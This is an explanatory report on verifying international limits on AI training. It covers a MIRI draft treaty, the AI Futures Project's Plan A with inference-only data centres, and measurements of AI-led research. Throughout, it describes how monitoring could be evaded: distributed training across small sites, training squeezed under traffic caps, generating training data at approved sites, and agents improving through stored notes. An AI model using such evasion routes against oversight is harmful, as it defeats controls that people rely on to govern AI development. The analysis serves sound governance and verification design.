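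The Bureau of Industry and Security presented this as a continuation of its practice under MTOPS. The new formula was easier to calculate and focused the controls on specialised machines, but it did not close the largest gap. It would also be a poor measure of AI hardware, since AI training now mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

### Export controls compared with an AI treaty

These rules controlled what American companies sold. They didn't limit the computers that Russia or China built, and neither country had promised to observe a limit. The system's closest thing to verification was a visit after delivery, which could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner ran on it. China allowed no visits until 1998, and a backlog of about 700 inspections remained in January 2002. Seventeen computers also reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. An IBM subsidiary pleaded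 guilty and was fined $8.5 million, and Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiation.

A treaty could give inspectors stronger rights and cover domestically built machines, but its parties would have to agree on each new limit. Even allies struggled to do this in 1993, when the United States wanted to raise the threshold for a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS and Japan would accept no more than 1,500.

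Special hardware might not have solved the inspectors' problem. One idea GAO collected in 2000 was to attach to each exported computer a device that would monitor it and report back to the United States. Government experts objected that this required the user's cooperation, that a user left alone with the device could tamper with it, and that it could not show what the computer was used for. Designers of AI verification are still working on all three problems.

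Faster chips made the MTOPS limits obsolete, but they are less of a threat to a FLOP threshold. A cap on the speed of a cluster could become obsolete as the MTOPS limits did, because each new generation of chips could reach it with fewer machines.

TSMC's dominance makes the supply of AI chips look easier to control than the supply of processors in the 1990s, when several companies competed. But American firms and their licensees made nearly all of those processors, and the controls still failed. The same processors went into huge numbers of personal computers and workstations, many sold through dealers, so no single company knew where they all were.

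AI chips are a mixed case by Goodman and colleagues' criteria. The largest collections sit in data centres that are hard to move or hide. But a single chip is small and costs tens of thousands of dollars, which many buyers can afford, and manufacturers have sold millions of them. For AI, the equivalent lower bound would be the largest cluster that somebody could assemble from chips that no government is tracking. Inspectors could not reliably enforce a treaty limit below that size, whatever powers the treaty gave them.

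## A draft treaty with limits on cluster size, and training spread across sites

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips under inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The researchers don't expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, but its specific numbers let readers work out how each limit would hold up as training methods change.

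### Limits on training and on clusters

The draft would treat training runs differently according to their size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal. This is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
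- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train freely.

Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, though anyone could keep running them. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so the ban would stop work that many companies were doing. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. One version of the draft writes these numbers into the articles, while the other uses named thresholds and gives the numbers as examples, which would probably make the numbers easier to negotiate.

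The draft treaty would also require any group of chips with more total computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to sit in a monitored facility. Chips would count as a group if they shared a building, had a link faster than 25 gigabits per second, or worked together over a network.

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold to fit the training limits. They assume that the chips use fast 8-bit arithmetic and achieve half their peak speed. Sixteen H100s would then need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore take impractically long to break the main ban if it worked alone. The ceiling on further training is easier to break, because the same 16 chips would reach 10^23 operations in about ten weeks.

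### Finding and inspecting the chips

Governments would start with the largest clusters. Owners would have to report their chips, and officials would check the reports against sales records, electricity use and interviews with technicians. The table gives the draft's timetable and its ratings of two methods that foreign inspectors could use.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration deadline | Satellite images | Supply-chain records |
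|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some use | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No use | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No use | Very useful |

Owners of clusters below 1,000 chips would have to move them into larger monitored facilities, but would still own them and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inside the data centres, inspectors would check that the chips ran existing models or did other permitted work.

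The FLOP limits apply wherever the computing happens, but some enforcement methods only work on large sites. According to the draft's ratings, power monitoring doesn't help against a cluster of 1,000 chips and satellite images don't help against one of 100, although 100 chips could complete a forbidden run in four months. The 16-chip limit depends on the assumption that a cluster too small to monitor is not part of something bigger. The legal definition covers small clusters that work together, but inspectors would first have to discover that they are connected. Sales records and whistleblowers are enforcement methods that don't depend on site size.

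If one country suspected another of hiding a site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the accused government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the order. But every member of the Executive Council would have to consent to each inspection, and the Council would begin with only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. This is a serious weakness because the treaty's hardest case is a secret project run by one of those two governments. The draft partly compensates by letting both use their own intelligence services and by promising asylum to whistleblowers.

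### Restricting research and changing the limits

The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips, forms of AI beyond machine learning, and distributed training that would work outside monitored facilities. A technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to monitor.

Scher and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because each gain in algorithmic efficiency means inspectors need to watch smaller clusters. If efficiency triples every year, the rate they cite, they think only a draconian system could last more than a few years, since ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

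To verify the research ban, inspectors would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and keep track of where specialists work and, in one version of the draft, their whereabouts. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring them might be feasible. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people could pursue a different kind of AI on commonly available hardware. The compute limits can last only if the research ban holds, and the ban is harder to verify than the limits.

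The procedure for changing the limits is much faster than the EU's. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and any member of the council could veto it. The technical body would also test models that developers had trained legally, to see whether the same amount of computation was producing more capable models than before. This is a sensible way to keep a proxy for capability up to date. But the United States or China could veto a tighter limit that hurt it, so such a limit might last only a month.

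### How training spreads across sites

Whether small clusters can add up to a large one depends mostly on how much data they need to exchange. In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, and a single step goes like this:

1. Each group processes a different batch of text and calculates how every weight should change to improve the model's predictions.
2. The groups send one another these proposed changes, called gradients, and average them.
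3. Every group applies the average, so the copies remain identical, and the next step begins.

The chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. No group can move on until the slowest has finished. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, cites Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by faulty chips or memory. Developers therefore prefer identical chips, stable hardware and very fast links, which are easiest to arrange in one place.

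Training a model with 72 billion weights produces 144 gigabytes of gradients per step, at two bytes for each weight's proposed change. A connection of one gigabit per second would take 19 minutes to carry them.

Distributed training reduces this traffic in two ways. Each site can train its own copy for many steps before the sites compare how far their weights have moved, average the movements and restart from the shared result. The sites can also compress what they send, for instance by leaving out the smallest changes. For a model with P weights and b bytes per change, the average traffic for each step is:

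T = b × P / (H × k)

H is the number of steps between exchanges and k is the compression factor. If the sites in the example exchanged data every 30 steps and compressed it 146-fold, the average data sent would fall to about 33 megabytes per step, which the same connection could carry in about a quarter of a second.

Spreading training across sites is less efficient, so a developer needs more total computation to get a model of the same quality. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges because each learns from different text, and averaging them gives a worse result than keeping them identical throughout. The drift tends to grow with the number of sites and the time between exchanges. Compressing the updates also loses information, although software can store what was left out and add it to the next update.

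Every site also needs enough memory for the whole model, unless the developer splits the model's layers among the sites. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites research showing that splitting the layers requires less communication, relative to computation, as models get larger.

### How far published runs have got

A public run in 2025 split a model of 7.5 billion weights between machines in that way. In March 2026 *Covenant-72B* (2026) described the training of a model almost ten times larger, which its developers called the largest collaborative run of its kind so far. They trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections and compressed the updates more than 146-fold. Participants could join and leave at any time, so the run had no fixed number of sites. The model performed about as well as models of similar scale trained in single data centres.

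That is a real achievement, but it is well short of the frontier. A later MIRI paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), puts Covenant-72B's training at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and rates the model as equal in quality to Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 140 times as much computation, by Epoch AI's estimate, and training Grok-3 took almost 1,000 times as much.

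For MIRI's draft, however, the relevant comparison is with its limit of 10^24 FLOP, not with the frontier. Covenant-72B used nearly half that much computation, so the draft would ban a run only slightly more than twice as large. Even at its actual size, Covenant-72B would need permission from inspectors in "the training facility", and it had no such facility. Transformer's headline verdict that decentralised training is not yet a policy nightmare is easier to accept for a limit of 10^26 FLOP than for one of 10^24.

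Large companies also spread training over several sites, for different reasons. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes volunteers pooling computers from companies linking enormous data centres because no single location can supply enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would draw more than 800 megawatts on average, so inspectors could easily find it. Only training spread across small sites threatens a system based on finding large buildings.

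### Twenty sites instead of one

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example between these extremes, in which a training run needs 100,000 H100s. At one site, the chips would draw about 120 megawatts, and foreign intelligence services would probably notice. If they were split evenly among 20 sites, each cluster of 5,000 chips would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt site would not stand out.

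At the speed that the draft treaty assumes, 100,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, while one cluster of 5,000 would take nearly eight months. If spreading the run over 20 such clusters at separate sites required 30% more computation, it would finish in about 15 days. The 30% is only Scher and Thiergart's illustration of how much extra computation a determined state could accept, and nobody has published a distributed run anywhere near this size. But the example does not depend on the exact figure, because even doubling the computation would add less than two weeks.

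Power use will become a weaker clue in any case. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chips' computation per watt. If that continued for four years, a site with the same computing power would draw less than one megawatt.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should mainly track chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start there and follow each chip through its sales. This would also avoid inspections of many data centres that have nothing to do with AI, some of which hold classified government networks that no state would willingly open. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use when Scher and Thiergart wrote. They would still monitor the construction of data centres as a second source of evidence.

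If clusters of 5,000 chips matter, inspectors need a record of nearly every advanced chip, including those in universities and small companies and those that changed hands before any register existed. That is a much larger task than watching the world's 50 largest data centres, which might be enough if only giant sites mattered. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. Even the lower figure would be enough for all 20 sites in the example. A register that began today would therefore miss many chips, though this would matter less as they aged.

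Six months after the draft treaty appeared, Rahman concluded that distributed training could let developers exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds, including MIRI's. Rahman recommended that governments require registration of clusters based on memory as well as computing speed. MIRI's definition of a cluster therefore needed amending before any government had considered adopting it.

### What low limits would cost

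Low limits would catch projects that few people consider dangerous. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a language model, publishing its code, data and results as it went. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model has 535 billion weights, uses 23 billion of them for each token, and is being trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the training takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times the threshold for the draft's ban. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a total of 2.7 × 10^24 and says the run uses 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each. Any one of those systems would exceed the cluster limit. The technical body could exempt work it considered safe, but the draft's examples are things like self-driving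 cars and medical technology, and a general-purpose language model would be a hard case.

The limits would also affect smaller laboratories. A university department with three eight-chip servers in one building would have to move them to a monitored site. Scher and colleagues reply that many people already rent computing remotely and that hardly any individuals own 16 H100s. That is a fair answer about hardware, but it doesn't address the wait for two rival governments to approve every experiment above 10^22 FLOP.

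The more inspectors needed to see, the more privacy would suffer. Cameras watching racks of chips reveal little, whereas a review of training data could expose medical records or trade secrets. The draft allows inspectors only supervised access and forbids them to remove data. Scher and Thiergart warn that the problem would be worse if consumer graphics cards could be pooled for serious training, because monitoring might then have to extend to privately owned computers. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice any large-scale pooling.

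Under the draft, governments would also have to accept that members could, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force against a project that threatens to produce superintelligence, including one in a country that never joined. A country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large clusters. These terms make sense to someone who sees the danger as Scher and colleagues do, but they acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government saw it that way in 2025. They suggest a gradual path, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information.

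A higher limit would be less burdensome and easier to verify. If the ban began at 10^26 FLOP, a single cluster of 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach it, so governments could leave most universities alone. Distributed training would reduce this advantage but not remove it, because a violator would still need a very large number of chips. However, 10^26 FLOP may already be enough to train a dangerous model.

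Even the low limits depend on a judgement by Scher and colleagues that, as of August 2025, existing models were not obviously so capable that using them would bring superintelligence much closer. If that stopped being true, the treaty would have to control inference as well as training, which they expect to be more intrusive and perhaps impossible. Eleven months later, *Pacing the Frontier* warned about automated AI research, which made that judgement look less secure.

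## Plan A: data centres restricted to running models

MIRI's draft treaty would stop almost all training of large models. *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters, proposes a milder approach called Plan A. The United States and China would keep developing AI, but slowly and with each able to see what the other was doing. Existing data centres would go on serving customers, with added equipment to prevent them from training new models, and training would move to new sites that outsiders could watch. The plan therefore relies on inference-only verification, or showing that a data centre runs existing models and does not train new ones.

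### The agreement and its estimates

Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, automated AI research would have produced superintelligence in 2030, but the two governments act in 2029 and delay it until 2040. Developers pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as good as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more capable ones safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, explained the reasoning in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

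Under the deal, both governments would first declare their chips, stop new training runs and refit existing data centres for inference. Meanwhile, they would build the new training sites, which would publish their research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Each side could also disable the computing power that the other had added since signing, for instance by withholding codes that new chips need to keep running. If the deal collapsed, neither side would then restart the race with far more computing power than before.

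MIRI's researchers want to inspect every cluster above 16 chips. Plan A would leave small clusters alone, because Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing useful for AI progress sits in large data centres that big companies own. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports the team's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mainly from the size and power use of data centres and from manufacturers' customer records. A government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with those chips.

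Kokotajlo also makes an argument that does not depend on the exact share. Anyone who thinks a hidden 1% could produce superintelligence in two years should also think that the leading companies, with vastly more chips, could do it in months, which makes the present race even more dangerous than it looks. But if progress depends heavily on computing, a small hidden project will fall behind. This argument is persuasive about chips but less so about ideas, because a hidden project could copy better algorithms from the open sites. The plan is meant to limit this by having capability grow mainly through added chips.

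The modelling behind these figures is rough. In a discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team gave a covert project about a 10% chance of building AI that matches top human experts before 2040 without being detected. This estimate assumes the project has about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The same person gave the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly degrading by then. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

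Kokotajlo expects the first verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion to develop and make, and each new data centre to cost perhaps 0.1 to 1% more. He thinks a crash programme could have the new system working in 6 to 18 months, while Alexander allows one to two years for the monitoring technology. A deal would not have to wait for it because, as Kokotajlo points out, inspectors could already visit data centres and confirm that the chips are unplugged and cold, although customers would lose the service those chips provide. On this view, building the tools early would let governments avoid an expensive shutdown at the start of an agreement.

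Alexander also expects the plan to reach an outer time limit in a few decades, when a university's computers can train a dangerous model. Either government could then hide enough hardware to do so, and no agreement between rivals who distrust each other would hold. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and a university can gather 100. If better algorithms and chips together cut the number of chips needed threefold each year, which is the rate Scher and colleagues cite for algorithms alone, the thousandfold gap would close in just over six years. For the gap to last 20 years, the number needed would have to fall only about 1.4-fold each year.

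Plan A aims to slow algorithmic progress. But a critic replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers who remain free to publish will probably find a far more efficient way for machines to learn, and that limits on giant data centres would not stop them.

### Limiting traffic between racks

AI chips sit in racks, tall cabinets that can each hold dozens of them. Two networks usually connect the racks in a large data centre. The back-end network carries the huge updates that chips exchange during training, and the front-end network carries prompts, answers and occasionally a new model. Plan A would physically remove the back-end network. The data centre could still run models much as before, provided engineers rewrote the software to keep each conversation's working data inside one rack.

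Inspectors would cap traffic on the front-end network as well as removing the back-end network, because the front-end network is also fast. By one rough estimate, it carries about 1 terabyte a second for each rack, compared with about 4 for the back-end network. A rack that serves text probably sends and receives only a few megabytes a second, so a cap of 10 megabytes a second might be enough. At that speed, a rack would need more than a day to send a single update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight.

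Low-communication training weakens the cap. With Covenant-72B's methods, a rack training a trillion-weight model might spend about 50 minutes sending data for every 5 minutes of computing, which would make training roughly ten times slower than normal. The slowdown could be larger, since Covenant-72B had about 20 participants at a time and a frontier run would need thousands of racks.

The share of chips outside inspection gives a rough target for the slowdown. If 1% of the world's computing is hidden, slowing training on the other 99% by much more than 100-fold gains little, because a cheater would do better to use the hidden chips. In the paper's most optimistic estimate, only 0.1% stays outside inspection, and the target is about 1,000-fold. A tenfold slowdown falls short of both targets.

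Early tests support the basic idea. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, MIRI's researchers describe experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. The engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype that limits the traffic of each tray of chips.

Bandwidth caps reveal nothing about the work being done, so a suspicious host can accept them easily. But a cap has to suit the AI of the day, and 10 megabytes a second suits a service that answers in text. A service that generates video has to send much more data, and an agent that watches a computer screen or controls a robot has to receive much more. As these uses grow, operators will ask for higher caps, and every increase will make secret training easier.

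### Proving that memory is empty

A rack used for training has to store the results, so inspectors could guard against training by erasing its memory at regular intervals. To prove this had worked, they would send the rack enough random data to fill its memory and then ask for the data back. A rack that returned everything correctly would have had no room to keep anything else. The operator would then reload only approved models.

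Wiping racks regularly would make a traffic cap much more effective. Under a cap of 10 megabytes a second, a rack can send out 36 gigabytes in an hour, which is less than 4% of a trillion-weight update. If inspectors wiped the rack every hour, they would erase the rest before it could be sent.

Wipes are still far too slow for this. In Amodo's first test, a provable wipe took about 24 hours and appears to have missed more than 100 terabytes of storage. A rack wiped for a day after each hour of work would serve customers only 4% of the time. A member of the Plan A team has suggested keeping solid-state drives outside the racks, which would remove the storage that the wipe missed and might cut the time to about 43 minutes. Sending the random data for the wipe over the old back-end network, under the inspectors' control, might cut it to minutes. Nobody seems to have tested either change.

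### Recording the traffic and replaying a sample

Caps and wipes make training harder without showing what the chips did. Replay is meant to show that, and it works in four steps:

1. Network taps copy everything that enters or leaves the cluster. They compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data, and record the time.
2. The operator keeps the data and declares which inputs, model and code produced each output.
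3. Inspectors pick outputs at random, after the operator has committed to the records.
4. A separate computer repeats the chosen work, and inspectors check that the inputs and results match the fingerprints.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The AI chips can then stay as they are, and neither side has to trust them. The taps are at the prototype stage. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists open questions, such as whether a split optical signal needs amplification and whether factories could make enough devices in time. He would start by demonstrating that an existing data centre can be refitted for inference only.

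Either the inspecting country or the host must also supply the computer that replays the work. If the inspecting country supplies it, inspectors can see exactly which program runs, but the host will worry about leaks. Cankaya estimates that physical isolation could limit secret transmissions to a few kilobits a second, for less than 1% of the data centre's cost. At one kilobit a second, a trillion-weight model would take about 250 years to leak, but a training method or a customer's private conversation is small enough to leak in minutes. If the host supplies the computer, the host's secrets are safe, but inspectors cannot read the program and learn only that the outputs are reproducible.

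Inspectors cannot always tell from a program's code whether it trains a model or only runs one. A host could disguise training code, and computer scientists have proved that no general method can classify every possible program by what it does. Plan A avoids this problem by requiring particular models and inference code to be approved in advance. Inspectors then only have to check that each sampled output came from an approved combination of model and code.

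Replay also has to reproduce the original results exactly. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the rounding differences can change a model's answer. Operators would need deterministic software, which gives identical results every time. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objects that every component would have to be deterministic, including outside vendors' secret code, and that any update could stop the replay from matching the original run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its deterministic software has minimal effect on performance, and Thinking Machines reports a performance loss of about 5%. The objection is strongest against replaying all of a company's training and research. An inference-only site runs a short list of approved programs, so engineers would have much less software to keep deterministic.

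### Why sampling makes expensive checks affordable

Inspectors don't need to replay much. If they check a random fraction p of all computations and the host falsifies k of them, the chance of catching none is:

(1 − p)^k ≈ e^(−pk)

Suppose the replay computer has 1% of the data centre's capacity and works ten times less efficiently because it has to imitate chips of another design. It can then check one computation in 1,000. A host that falsified 1,000 computations would have a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one that falsified 5,000 would have less than a 1% chance. If each computation is small, 5,000 of them would contribute almost nothing to a large training run.

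By the same reasoning, zero-knowledge proofs could become practical, although many researchers consider them too computationally demanding. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data it used. The host would publish a fingerprint of an approved model and then prove that a given token came from running that model on the recorded input. Inspectors would never see the weights, and neither side would have to supply a trusted computer. But when an independent analyst tried this on tiny models, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation.

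Inspectors could ask for proof of one token in every billion. Even if proving a token took a million times as much computing as generating it, the proofs would use only about 0.1% of the data centre's computing. At that sampling rate, the host could expect to falsify around a billion tokens before being caught, which amounts to a few gigabytes of hidden data.

Specialists in these proofs have since pointed out that the calculation leaves out the context. A model's next token depends on all the text before it, so the host may have to prove the processing of all that text too. With 10,000 tokens of context, this would increase the computation required another 10,000-fold. The table compares the three cases.

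| Method | Cost relative to the original work | Share checked | Computing needed | False items before a likely catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on less efficient hardware | 10 times | 1 in 1,000 computations | 1% | About 1,000 |
| Proof of one token | 1 million times | 1 in 1 billion tokens | 0.1% | About 1 billion |
| Proof including 10,000 tokens of context | 10 billion times | 1 in 10 trillion tokens | 0.1% | About 10 trillion |

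Ten trillion tokens is more than half of what the Marin project is using to train its entire model, so sampling no longer offers much protection in the last case. Better proof methods are apparently on the way, but they will also have to be free of programming errors, because flaws in earlier proof systems have allowed people to prove false statements undetected. For now, Cankaya's draft design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, mainly uses replay in isolated rooms and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

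### Limiting what goes into each answer

Reuter and colleagues (2026) have proposed a way to rule out training without reading the program at all. They call a data centre's work compartmentalised if its traffic can be divided into pairs, each consisting of an input and the output it produced, that meet three limits:

- input size ≤ A
- output size ≤ B
- computation needed to get from the input to the output ≤ C

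The model's weights and the inference code don't count as input, because the host commits to them at the start and then keeps them fixed. An ordinary answer fits easily within tight limits, and even a million-token prompt is only about 2 megabytes.

Training would not fit within the limits for running a model. Suppose a host trained on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards. Reproducing the finished model from the frozen starting point would take about a million times as much data and computation as reproducing one long answer. Splitting the run into small steps that each looked like an answer would not help, because each step starts from the weights and other records left by the previous one. These would count as input because they are not part of the frozen starting point. For a large current model they take up 10 to 20 terabytes, which is 5 to 10 million times the size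 of the million-token prompt.

Those margins leave the host considerable room to find workarounds. The method lets the host keep its code private, which makes it attractive for use between rivals. But it is new, and outside researchers are still working out whether it does everything claimed for it. It is also unclear how inspectors could confirm that the frozen model is an approved one without examining it.

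### Reinforcement learning

All these methods assume that running a model and improving it are different activities. The first difficulty is reinforcement learning, much of which is inference. An approved model at an inference-only site could write millions of attempted proofs or programs, and a developer could train on the best of them elsewhere. Every attempt would replay correctly and stay within Reuter and colleagues' limits.

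The checks become useful again when the improved model has to return to the inference site. Developers want fresh attempts from the latest version, so they would have to keep sending new weights there. Traffic caps would slow each delivery, wipes would erase unapproved weights, and replay would show that the outputs no longer matched the approved model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that developers could probably work around today's prototypes. With stricter measures, including wiping every few minutes and recomputing more of the outputs, governments could probably gain at least a year if they acted early enough.

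The rule on what an inference-only site may do needs rewriting. If it bans only changes to a model's weights, the site could still produce training data for someone else. A revised rule could also limit bulk production of this data, much as the EU already counts the compute used to generate private training data towards a model's total training compute. Enforcing that limit would mean asking large customers what they do with the outputs, but Plan A promises that data centres serving customers will stay private.

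A simpler rule about how companies divide their computing would have the same problem. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States could start by requiring its own AI companies to use 80% of their computing to serve customers and 20% for research and training, compared with perhaps half for each now. He thinks the government would need little capacity to enforce this. But generating attempts looks so much like serving customers that a company might report it as either. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues more generally that neither a model's total training computation nor the split between training and inference is enough for inspectors to rule out covert development.

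### A model that learns while it serves users

Some future models may adjust their weights continually as they work, so that an assistant gets better at a company's business over several months. The technical checks would hinder this learning. After the first adjustment, the model would no longer match the approved version, so replay would fail. A wipe would erase what the assistant had learned. Under Reuter and colleagues' scheme, the adjusted weights would count as new input and probably exceed the limit. At one byte per changed weight, altering only 0.1% of a trillion weights would produce about a gigabyte of changes, 500 times the size of a million-token prompt.

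Inspectors would therefore detect the learning but could not tell whether it came from a popular product or a forbidden training run. If most customers came to expect assistants that learn, a ban on all changes to weights would shut down much of the industry, and governments would be under pressure to abandon the ban.

A more durable rule would permit small changes and limit how they accumulate. The operator could record a fingerprint of every update, keep each customer's changes separate and return to the approved model after a fixed period. Inspectors would replay samples of both the updates and the answers. Keeping the changes separate matters most, because merging thousands of small updates into one model is a form of distributed training. Nobody yet knows how large an update can be before it adds a dangerous capability, so the first limits would be partly guesswork.

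### A model that improves through its notes

A model can also improve without any change to its weights. Suppose an AI agent keeps notes on which methods failed, which tools worked and how it solved earlier problems, and reads them before each new task. After a year it may perform much better. Ord's analysis of inference scaling supports this, since computation after release can add capability that a limit on training does not cover.

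Replay still works perfectly here, because the notes are part of the recorded input and a second computer with the same notes will produce the same answer. Traffic caps have little effect, because a million tokens of notes take up only 2 megabytes. Wipes could erase the notes inside a rack, but the agent would read them again from outside. Each task would also stay within Reuter and colleagues' limits, even though its output becomes the input of the next task and the improvement builds up over thousands of tasks.

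So the inspectors would correctly report that no training had taken place, even though the system had become more capable. It is uncertain how much this matters. Notes of that size hold about 500,000 times less data than the weights of a trillion-weight model, which suggests they cannot replace a large training run. But a short description of a better method can be very useful, especially to a model that is as good as a human expert and can act on it.

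The rule for approving models needs rewriting here. Governments would have to approve a model together with its stored notes and retest the combination from time to time, because the notes can change. They could also limit the size of the notes or how long an agent may keep them. The recorded fingerprints would help by showing which notes the agent had used and when those notes changed.

### Changing the rules after the equipment is in place

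Some tools could adapt to such revisions more easily than others. A traffic cap fits one kind of service, and inspectors would have to recalibrate it as services changed. Network taps are more flexible. In Cankaya's draft, the taps only collect evidence and a separate process evaluates it, so inspectors could apply a new definition of training to recordings from the same devices.

Governments would also need a way to agree on the new definition. Plan A would not create a global authority to settle it, and Kokotajlo accepts that the early years would be messy. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would argue, bargain and threaten when they saw something they disliked, until a more formal process developed. That might be enough for an obvious violation. An assistant that learns from its customers is a harder case, because each government could honestly describe its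 own companies' version as a service and its rival's as training.

Engineers could examine some of these cases before any negotiation starts. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes a working cluster on which an independent team would attack claims such as "this cluster ran only inference" and publish the results, including failures. The company develops verification technology and has an interest in the project, but it would not see the test plan in advance. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, which also builds verification equipment, calls for many teams to design systems for different claims instead of settling on one plan. Running tests on a cluster whose models learned from users or kept long notes would show whether anyone can still test the claim "only inference".

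## Audits of research computing when AI does the research

Plan A's inspectors would look for forbidden training at data centres that should only run models. They would face a different problem where research is allowed but must go slowly. Suppose a thousand AI agents each change one detail of a training method, train a small model to test the change, and pass on whatever helped. A few months later, the company combines forty of these changes in a training run no larger than its last one and gets a much better model. None of the experiments comes near a FLOP threshold, and the final run crosses no threshold that the previous one hadn't.

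An inspector would need to measure something other than the size of a run, most obviously the speed of progress. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that even people with unusual access to a company struggle to measure that speed.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its AI model, Claude, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. When AI leads a task, it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated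 how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it. Anthropic therefore relied on its own models for the ratings, which cover who does the work but not how fast it goes.

OpenAI instead measured how often its agents succeeded. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimated that in October they completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. In a September post, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI had cautioned that although its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, overall progress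 would probably not increase as fast as those counts.

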